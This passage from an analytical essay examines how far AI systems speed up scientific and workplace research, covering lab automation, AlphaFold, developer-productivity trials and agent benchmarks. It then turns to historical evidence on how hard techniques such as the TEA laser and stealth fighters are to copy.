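These results are a long way from a treatment. Gottweis and colleagues warn that a drug that works on cells may fail in patients because too little of it reaches the cancer or because it has other effects on the body. Binimetinib, for example, stopped most of the leukaemia cells at very low concentrations, but an earlier trial had found little benefit in patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, it recommended the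 drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, much like those in the earlier trial. Both suggestions have a plausible explanation, but only a trial could show whether either is right.

The most striking result came from microbiology. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the explanation. They put the question to Co-Scientist, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the system had also been given an earlier paper by the group that contained part of the answer. The question itself was another hint, of the kind Gowers counts in mathematics. Co-Scientist produced only a hypothesis, and the researchers had done the experiments that supported it.

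In these projects, ideas were easy to get but hard to test. For leukaemia alone, oncologists chose five of 30 candidates, and each would need years of further work before doctors could prescribe it. A better system could help most by ranking the right candidate higher.

### A disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic set up a biology research group in the spring of 2026 and announced the group's first discovery on September 23, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents, copies of the model that work without step-by-step instructions, searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look.

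One agent noticed a row of short repeated sequences next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic claims Claude was the first to recognize the repeats and a second, unknown protein as parts of a larger system.

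Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or even months. The agents spent a total of about 20,000 hours on it (950 × 21), far more than one person works in a few months. They saved calendar time by working in parallel, but there is no sign that they needed less work than an expert would have.

Within days, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed the claim that Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its findings with Claude. Anthropic denies that Claude got the discovery from the team.

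Outsiders can't easily settle this, because they don't know everything in Claude's training data. Independent discovery is quite possible, since many people had access to the underlying DNA sequences. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a team at Stanford had separately described a comparable system. If Claude had no access to the Copenhagen findings, it noticed something in existing records that very few people had seen. If it had access, the search is much weaker evidence of discovery and may show only that Claude could find a result it had already been given.

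Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Human scientists carried out all the experiments. The early results suggest that the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but other scientists have not reviewed them. A fast search of existing records showed that the system was worth studying, but finding out what it does will take more laboratory work.

### Letting the model choose the experiments

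In a closed-loop experiment, the model also learns from the results of its suggestions. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tried this with molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and put the joined DNA into bacteria, which copy it. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a standard procedure 79 times as efficient, measured by the number of correct copies from a fixed amount of DNA. GPT-5 proposed 44 variants of the joining step over five rounds. Scientists tested the variants and returned the results without adding ideas of their own.

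Most of this gain came from a good first set of guesses rather than from feedback. The joining step became 2.6 times as efficient over the five rounds. The step that puts DNA into the bacteria became 36 times as efficient after GPT-5 proposed 13 variants in a single round, with no results to learn from. The best variant was a simple change in how the scientists handled the cells, one that biologists usually avoid because they consider the cells too fragile.

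The smaller gain is the more interesting example of reasoning. GPT-5 added two proteins that biologists had studied for years but, as far as OpenAI knows, had never used together in a practical method. Each protein alone made the reaction less efficient, so someone who tested one change at a time would have rejected both. The improvement was still modest. An earlier researcher's addition had produced about a 2.5-fold improvement, and OpenAI doesn't expect the new version to replace the simpler standard one.

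The scientists tested each variant only once in the first screening, and many of the best performers did less well when retested. The study also didn't compare GPT-5 with a biologist or a standard optimization program given the same 57 trials, so it can't show whether GPT-5 needed fewer tests than either would have.

People still did the lab work better than a robot that repeated part of it. The robot measured a 2.13-fold gain for one of GPT-5's variants, close to the 2.39-fold gain that people measured, but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. Its results were good enough for comparing two procedures, but not for getting the most out of either.

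Robots did most of the bench work in a larger project at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, used GPT-5 to look for cheaper ways to make proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, and robots combined the ingredients and measured how much fluorescent protein each mixture made. GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698.

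The earlier recipe came from university researchers who had also searched systematically. Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* how they chose mixtures using statistical designs, a machine-learning program and their own expertise. They tested 1,231 of about two million possible combinations of ingredients in roughly 175 hours of laboratory work.

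| Project | Rounds | Variants tested | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein recipe, university researchers | 43 | 1,231 | added chemicals about 15 times cheaper |
| Protein recipe, GPT-5 | 6 | 29,527 | total cost 40% below the researchers' recipe |
| Joining DNA, GPT-5 | 5 | 44 | 2.6 times as efficient |
| Putting DNA into bacteria, GPT-5 | 1 | 13 | 36 times as efficient |

GPT-5 used about 24 times as many mixtures as the university researchers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because further savings are harder to find once somebody has made the easy ones, and the two projects measured different costs. But the Ginkgo project provides no evidence that GPT-5 learned more from each mixture than people using standard methods. Its advantage was that it could design thousands of experiments and the robots could run them.

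People's work also contributed to the saving. Performance jumped in the fourth round, after Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the university researchers' paper. Because so many things changed at once, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

The cost figures also support this. The best mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre, compared with 2.39 for the earlier recipe. At the old cost per litre, the higher yield would have cut the cost to about $550 a gram. Much of the remaining saving came from using less extract and less DNA, which together made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost. Smith and colleagues list these lower amounts as standard for all their reactions, so people seem to have set them rather than GPT-5. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that made more protein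 from less of these ingredients.

GPT-5 did so partly from knowledge it already had. Before anyone showed it the university researchers' paper, it had suggested several of the ingredients that made their recipe cheap. Only two of the 480 plates of mixtures it designed contained a serious mistake, though a program had already rejected unworkable designs. People wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded materials, bought new ingredients and fixed solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately.

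The final recipe may not suit every protein. When the team tested one of the best mixtures on 12 others, the mixture produced detectable amounts of nine and larger, easily visible amounts of six. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the company has demonstrated the savings for only one protein and one production system.

### When the laboratory misreads its results

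The Ginkgo robots could measure success by how brightly a mixture glowed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where success was much harder to measure. Software chose recipes for new materials by comparing them with published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other software then identified each product from the way it scattered X-rays. When a recipe failed, the system used the result to choose another.

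The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Recipes based on the published literature produced 35 of them, and the other six depended on feedback from failed attempts. Even on the team's account, most of the success came from reusing what chemists had already recorded.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the software's reading of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. The predicted materials also had each element in its own fixed positions, whereas in many of the real products different elements probably shared positions at random, which would make them known materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but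 defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do.

The robots had mixed and heated the powders successfully. The main problem was that the laboratory lacked a reliable way to tell what it had made, rather than any lack of dexterity or speed. This is especially serious in a closed loop, because the system uses each mistaken result to choose its next experiments, and running more experiments won't correct the mistake.

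### Fifty years of protein structures

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is the best example of AI replacing laboratory tests with prediction. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. A 2020 contest tested AlphaFold and other methods on proteins whose measured shapes had not yet been published. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that AlphaFold's typical error was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best method's error was nearly three times as large.

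AlphaFold needed no new measurements of the proteins in the contest, but it had learned from many measurements of other proteins. Scientists have collected protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and it held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold. The archive's managers estimate that a structure costs roughly $100,000 to measure, so measuring them all again would cost about $17 billion.

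By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Dividing $17 billion by that number gives about $85 per protein. In the formula D/n + d, the training data D was enormous, but so was the number of tasks n, and most new proteins required no further structural measurements. Several generations of laboratory scientists had made this large lead in speed possible.

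AlphaFold also relied on databases of protein sequences from many species. If two parts of a protein tend to change together across species, they probably touch when the protein folds. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped considerably when a protein had few known relatives, so the program still depends on data about the protein whose structure it predicts.

Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario began with an AI working out how proteins fold. AlphaFold shows he was right to think a machine could predict the shapes of proteins without testing each one. But it learned to do so from a huge collection of solved examples, which is much less surprising than working them out from basic physics. It also does only part of what his scenario requires, since knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to predict everything it will do in a living cell. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions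 with experimental data, found that even some confident ones were wrong in places, and recommended treating them as hypotheses.

Few fields have an archive like this. Protein scientists agreed on a common format, and journals came to require authors to deposit their structures. Much of medicine has nothing comparable, because failed experiments often go unpublished. Gottweis and colleagues list this as a weakness of Co-Scientist, which can't learn from unpublished failures. A foundry might have decades of records of spoiled castings, but they would be of little use if nobody had recorded the furnace temperature.

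### What automation speeds up

Automated laboratories could build new archives much faster than people built the Protein Data Bank. OpenAI argues that much of biology is slow because scientists must repeat experiments many times, and that automated laboratories can remove this obstacle. The Ginkgo project supports part of this argument. A mixture normally took 20 hours to react, so running 29,527 of them one after another would have taken 67 years. The robots ran them in large batches and finished within six months.

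If every mixture in a round had reacted at the same time, six rounds would have needed only five days of reaction time. Most of the six months therefore went on other things, such as preparing and checking materials, obtaining new ingredients and waiting for machines that other projects were using. Much of this could become faster. The last three rounds took only two months, although they included more than half of the mixtures.

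More robots would help less when rounds of experiments must be done in sequence, because robots can't speed up a biological process. Each round of the cloning project took one or two days, which is quick for biology because bacteria multiply rapidly. Testing a new way of raising laboratory mice would take weeks for each generation.

Tests of medicines in people can take much longer. Doctors could give a leukaemia drug to a thousand patients at once, but they would still have to wait five years to learn how many survived that long. They might get an earlier answer by counting the leukaemia cells left after a few months of treatment. But they would first need evidence from patients followed for longer that this count predicts survival, and even then it might not do so for a drug that works in a new way.

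## Learning on the job: trials and studies in workplaces

Laboratories that do the same work can still differ in small ways that a newcomer has to learn. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model to do this would be easy.

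The researcher was probably right about the slides, but Patel thinks he or she overlooked what makes the biologist valuable. A model trained on one laboratory's slides may not work in another that prepares them differently, and the biologist's job includes many other small tasks that change from day to day. Nobody has to build a training process for each task, because she learns from experience and from what colleagues tell her.

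In the formula D/n + d, the difficulty is that n is small. If collecting labelled slides and training a model costs $20,000, a thousand laboratories could split the cost at $20 each. But if the model suits only one laboratory, it must pay the full amount, even though a colleague could have taught a new technician the same task in an afternoon.

Patel also infers from AI companies' spending that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. They pay for exercises that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which he thinks would be pointless if they did. This is weak evidence, because teaching a common tool once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers, but argues that most jobs also require a lot of company-specific knowledge.

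*Training AI will take longer than you think*, a 2025 post by David Hugh-Jones on his blog Wyclif's Dust, argues that even an AI that reasons better than anyone would need time to learn a new job, as a very clever person does. Hugh-Jones doubts that the tacit skills of a town planner in Leeds would all carry over to Bristol, so he expects AI to master fields one at a time. But a planner who moves to Bristol still has some of the skills needed there, and a better learner might need much less time to pick up the rest.

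### Developers who knew their code

Programmers also build up knowledge of one particular workplace. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested how much AI helped people who already had this knowledge. The 16 developers had worked on the projects in the trial for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

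The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them taking an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

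Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for why AI slowed developers down and found evidence for five, one of which was undocumented knowledge of the code. One developer said the AI acted like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong places. Another knew that a certain line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions, but found this background very hard to give the model. AI also slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well. On unfamiliar tasks it could be very useful, and one developer estimated it had saved him three hours with a tool he had never used.

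This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from interviews and from comparisons between small groups of tasks. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, but bad suggestions could result from poor programming just as easily as from a lack of information about the project. Some local knowledge is also already in the project's files, where an AI that reads quickly can find it. Cursor sometimes found information about the code that the developer lacked. When one developer asked how his project tested a certain kind of change, Cursor found a function for it that he hadn't known existed.

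The trial measured whether AI helped experts, not how quickly the AI learned what they knew. A talented new employee might also have slowed the experts down at first.

The models in that trial are now well out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval: 15% less to 9% more).

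METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours alone. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took.

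The missing tasks probably make AI look less useful than it was. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis by an outside author, estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. One of its developers wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had held back important or daunting tasks. He also found that later models needed far less guidance.

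The second trial provides little evidence about local knowledge. The new developers' projects included smaller and younger ones, where less unwritten knowledge should have built up. If that knowledge were the main obstacle, AI should have helped these developers more than the returning ones. The estimates show the opposite, but their intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

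METR (2026) ran a survey in the spring, a method that avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. However, METR warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately, as the developers in the first trial had shown.

### Unpublished research questions

Members of a research group know which ideas have already failed and what their colleagues would find convincing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents could do research without this knowledge. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, separate funds for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who had submitted the original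 paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

One question was whether changing a language model's parameters could control its personality traits separately. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the prediction paper 1 out of 6.

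David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand and that its results didn't hold when it tried ten. It had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured success by counting words typical of that trait, which could be circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few warning signals from inside the prediction model and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen called this "proof by example". He also found that the alternative the agent recommended largely repeated published work.

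More experience in the field would have prevented some of these mistakes. Nguyen knew from his own work that the agent's signals fail, so someone in his group could have told it to try something else. Africa knew that the harmful behaviours the agent was trying to produce are hard to bring about, and blamed the agent's small, homemade training sets for its failure. But some of the missing knowledge was publicly available. Africa suggested taking the traits from an established list used by psychologists, and the work that the other paper repeated had already been published.

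Other failures had little to do with knowledge of the field. The agent working on personality planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new ones after that, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both ended with over half of their budget for the model unspent.

The agents also made poor use of good advice. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that Africa and Nguyen later raised, including the hand-picked traits, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A colleague with years of experience could have told the agents which criticisms mattered most, but they might have treated that advice the same way.

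Kirgis and colleagues repeated the prediction project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. This agent did find a dataset with real changes to test its method on, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days.

The study covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the main researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The study did not test skilled people from outside the field, who might also have failed to write a publishable paper in six days. It therefore shows that the agents fell short of the experts' standard, but not that they learned the field less well than a human newcomer would have.

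### Agents at OpenAI

Researchers at an AI company can correct agents during a task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

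The figure doesn't show why people intervened. A researcher might have corrected a mistake, supplied a fact the agent couldn't have known, or changed the goal. Only the first would clearly indicate a failure by the agent.

OpenAI's account of its own work also suggests that agents can use local knowledge. Its researchers say agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems, which outsiders know little about. Fewer people now attend the sessions where staff help researchers with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Requests for help on a main internal channel have also fallen. However, the company is describing its own products, and its account doesn't establish that the agents learned anything lasting, since they may have read the relevant code and documents each time.

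### Substitutes for continual learning

AI companies usually release models with fixed parameters, so a firm that uses one needs another way to give it local knowledge, such as putting the firm's documents in the model's input. The largest inputs now hold about a million tokens, enough for several long books. But the code for an average project in METR's first trial would take about 11 million tokens, assuming ten tokens a line.

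Retrieval gets around this limit by using a program to search the firm's files and put only the most relevant passages into the input. But it is hard to know when to search and what to search for. For example, an agent about to delete an odd-looking line of code may have no reason to look for the old message that explains why the line is needed.

An agent can also write notes for itself and read them later, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Notes can record things that no document contains, such as which attempts failed. However, the agent has to judge what will matter later, and if it writes down a wrong conclusion, it may repeat the mistake every time it reads the note.

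In fine-tuning, developers train a model further on a firm's own examples, which changes its parameters so that it doesn't have to read the examples again. Becker and colleagues thought fine-tuning on a particular project might have made AI more helpful in their trial. But somebody has to collect and check the examples, and Patel says that work isn't worth doing for each small part of a job. The firm may also have to repeat the training when it switches to a newer model.

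A reader replying to Patel's essay suggested that notes and in-context learning could eventually substitute for continual learning. That depends on how much agents improve with practice.

### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI has measured learning on the job with Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which players explore a wilderness. The part that Epoch uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch gives agents the rules and lets them keep notes between playthroughs. It also tells them that only the last few playthroughs count, so they can use the earlier ones to experiment.

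In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored higher than older ones, but only because they started out better. The agents tried few of the possible card decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst.

They also kept making the tactical mistake of taking too much fatigue. Obstacles and hostile creatures cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and can play for about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, compared with about five for random play.

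Epoch then began comparing agents that had ten playthroughs with agents that had only two. It takes the better of each agent's last two scores and counts the difference as the gain from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that this gain was negative or indistinguishable from zero at the time of an outside audit in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives after practice in one setting, and other leading models were completing two or three more.

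This is good evidence that some agents now improve with repeated work in one setting, without changes to their parameters. But ten playthroughs would take an experienced person only 20 to 40 hours, or about a working week. Epoch also tried 18 playthroughs and found the extra ones made little difference. It stopped running these longer trials in September, so the results may underestimate what later models can learn.

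The software around a model can matter as much as practice. Epoch found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (nearly three more objectives) when the software summarized the model's history sooner. The outside auditors, Generality Labs, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether agents do this on their own.

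Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used it too. Epoch banned the card because it let players avoid many of the decisions the test was meant to measure. The ban makes sense for a benchmark, but an employer would probably be pleased with a worker who found such a shortcut.

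### Missing information or poor learning

An agent may do badly at a job because nobody has given it the information it needs. A new employee can ask colleagues questions and overhear why the last project failed, while an agent may get only a short request and a folder of code. Patel doesn't think missing information is the main problem. He argues that a model could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, so if it learned as people do, it would be easier to bring in than a new employee. This assumes the firm would let it read everything and somebody had written down what mattered.

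Epoch's experiments help to separate the two explanations. When Epoch gave agents an experienced player's advice on tactics and strategy, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained far below the expert's score of 20, so missing information was only part of the problem. Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions, which helped more. The first guide had evidently left out some of what the agents needed, though exact instructions also leave a player less to work out.

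The workplace evidence is also mixed. OpenAI's agents fix internal systems well when they have access to them, which suggests that access matters a lot. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study didn't change direction even with detailed criticism of their work, and more information probably wouldn't have helped.

Access would be easy to provide for the biologist's slides. She could label 50 photographs, add a sentence about each doubtful dot, and have a program include them in a model's input whenever the model examined a new slide. If this worked, nobody would need to train a model for her laboratory. But her job includes many other small judgements, and someone would have to notice each one and collect examples for it too.

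## What history shows about copying a technique

A new technician in the biologist's laboratory can watch her label slides and ask about the doubtful ones, but a rival laboratory that wants to copy her methods may have only her published papers. Companies and governments have often been in the rival's position. Their experience gives some idea of how much of a technique copiers can learn from documents and finished products, and how much they have to rediscover.

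### The cost of imitation

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study to measure what it costs to copy a new product. It covered 48 products from American companies that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the original maker estimated what a copy would require. The study included only legal copying and counted every expense from research to building a factory and starting to sell.

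Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that copying cost about 65% as much as the original innovation on average and took about 70% as long. If an inventor spent $10 million and five years on a product, a typical copier would need about $6.5 million and three and a half years.

Few products were close to these averages. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, adds that for about half of the products, copying cost less than 40% or more than 90% as much as inventing. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to invent. In many of these cases, long experience with similar products had given the original maker know-how that its patents did not disclose and its rivals could not easily get.

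The 65% figure probably overstates how much knowledge the copiers had to rediscover, because it also includes what they spent on factories and marketing. If these made up half of the inventor's costs and the copier paid them in full, the copier's research and development would cost only 30% as much as the inventor's, since 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 65. But most of the copiers were probably established companies in the same industry, and a newcomer would have had more to learn.

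About three-quarters of the products were chemicals or drugs, which may be unusually easy to copy. Mansfield notes that a rival could often work out the composition of a new drug quickly and cheaply. A metallurgist can also find the composition of a turbine blade, but the composition doesn't show how the foundry cooled the casting.

For two unpatented products, the companies thought a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the inventor would have had to publish information it was keeping secret. So a document can save a copier a lot of work if its author knows what matters and is willing to write it down.

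### The TEA laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which documents were not enough to copy a technique. In the early 1970s he followed British physicists who were trying to build their own version of a new gas laser. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser works at normal air pressure, where electricity passing through a gas usually forms a spark that stops the laser from working. Its inventors, at a Canadian defence laboratory, avoided this by using electrical pulses too short for a spark to develop.

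The laser was neither large nor expensive. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) puts the cost of the equipment at £500 to £2,000 and reports that anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, about 18 months after the Canadians announced the laser, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Often one visit wasn't enough, and the physicists had to call again after their first attempt failed. Twice, physicists tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

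Authors deliberately left out some of the necessary information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove the work was done but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Physicists could be just as guarded in person, answering a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteering nothing more.

Other information was missing because nobody had thought to record it. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. The circuit diagram showed that it was connected to the top electrode, but not how close it had to be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the wire to the electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

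Even the experts did not know exactly which details mattered. One of the Canadians noticed that another laboratory's laser worked only because of a property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant. Physicists also believed that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely to a mathematical curve, which one laboratory found impossible. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved about six months and £2,000.

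The study is good evidence that skilled people can fail to reproduce a technique from its published description, but weaker evidence that they always need personal contact. Collins chose a new experimental field partly because it suited his argument, and the first articles were short and written to claim priority. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers, though one laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the measurements. A British laboratory and a French one were also no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so others could invent much of it themselves.

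Some techniques take much longer to spread. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Western physicists failed to repeat these measurements for about 20 years. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, but the exact method was too subtle to put into words. A group in Glasgow succeeded only after physicists from Glasgow and Moscow visited each other's laboratories.

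### When practice stops

If part of a technique exists only as people's skill, it can disappear when they retire. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that when people stop practising a skill, it can be lost, and later generations may have to reinvent it.

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli describe a case in which the United States had to copy its own invention (*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, 2019). In the 1980s it made a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. When the government later needed more, there were few records of the process, and almost everyone who had known how to make it had retired or left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. Poor records contributed to the difficulty as much as lost skill did, so the case doesn't show that the process was impossible to write down.

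### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli use such cases to argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. They say copying is cheaper than inventing only if the copier already has, or can easily get, most of the necessary equipment and skills, and if the inventor's knowledge spreads before the product becomes obsolete. They think growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet.

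A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If any two components could interfere with each other, engineers would have 44,850 pairs to check with 300 components and about 45 billion with 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers still have to find the ones that do. The F-22, an American stealth fighter, also has 1.7 million lines of code.

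Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain launched a new kind of battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than earlier ones and carried many more large guns. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships but produced comparable battleships within three to five years. German companies already made excellent steel and chemicals, and could use the same skills to make armour and shells.

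China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had far more money than Germany, could buy technology from abroad and obtained a lot of information by hacking. Even so, Gilli and Gilli judge that its fighter was inferior to the F-22 about 20 years later. Japan had the inventor's help and had worked with American companies for decades, but the fighter it developed from the F-16 was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

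Stolen plans can also be useless without the right machines. According to Gilli and Gilli, Soviet spies learned how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of export controls. In this case, a large part of the obstacle was equipment, which could be bought.

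The comparison between battleships and fighters is limited because it rests mainly on two cases, and a stealth fighter is exceptionally complex. Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), accepts the argument for the most advanced weapons but points out that many important ones, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to copy. He also notes that the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies. Germany therefore had less to learn than the ship's reputation suggests.

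In the second part of their reply to Farley, The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that China was behind in engines and aircraft software as well as stealth. They say even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Jet engines are easy to examine but hard to make. According to their original article, a gap that is off by a tenth of a millimetre can cause serious problems, and only a handful of companies can build modern engines for combat aircraft.

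China has since made considerable progress. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017 with Russian engines, but newer J-20s use Chinese ones. Photographs of two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight appeared in December 2024. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) quotes a 2021 US Defense Department report that put China "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies". MITRE's report still lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology as a limit on China's approach.

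Outsiders can't tell how well the Chinese aircraft would perform against American ones, or how much of the progress came from copying rather than China's own research. The record fits a modest version of the Gillis' argument, in which complexity delays a well-funded copier by many years but doesn't stop it.

Gilli and Gilli also doubted in 2019 that AI would change this, because they thought it could add to human creativity and intuition but not replace them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make that hard to defend as a general claim. Their point about tests is stronger. When engineers developed the F/A-18 fighter, computer models failed to predict a problem with the aircraft, and the company had to find a solution through extensive ground and flight tests.

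### Learning by making

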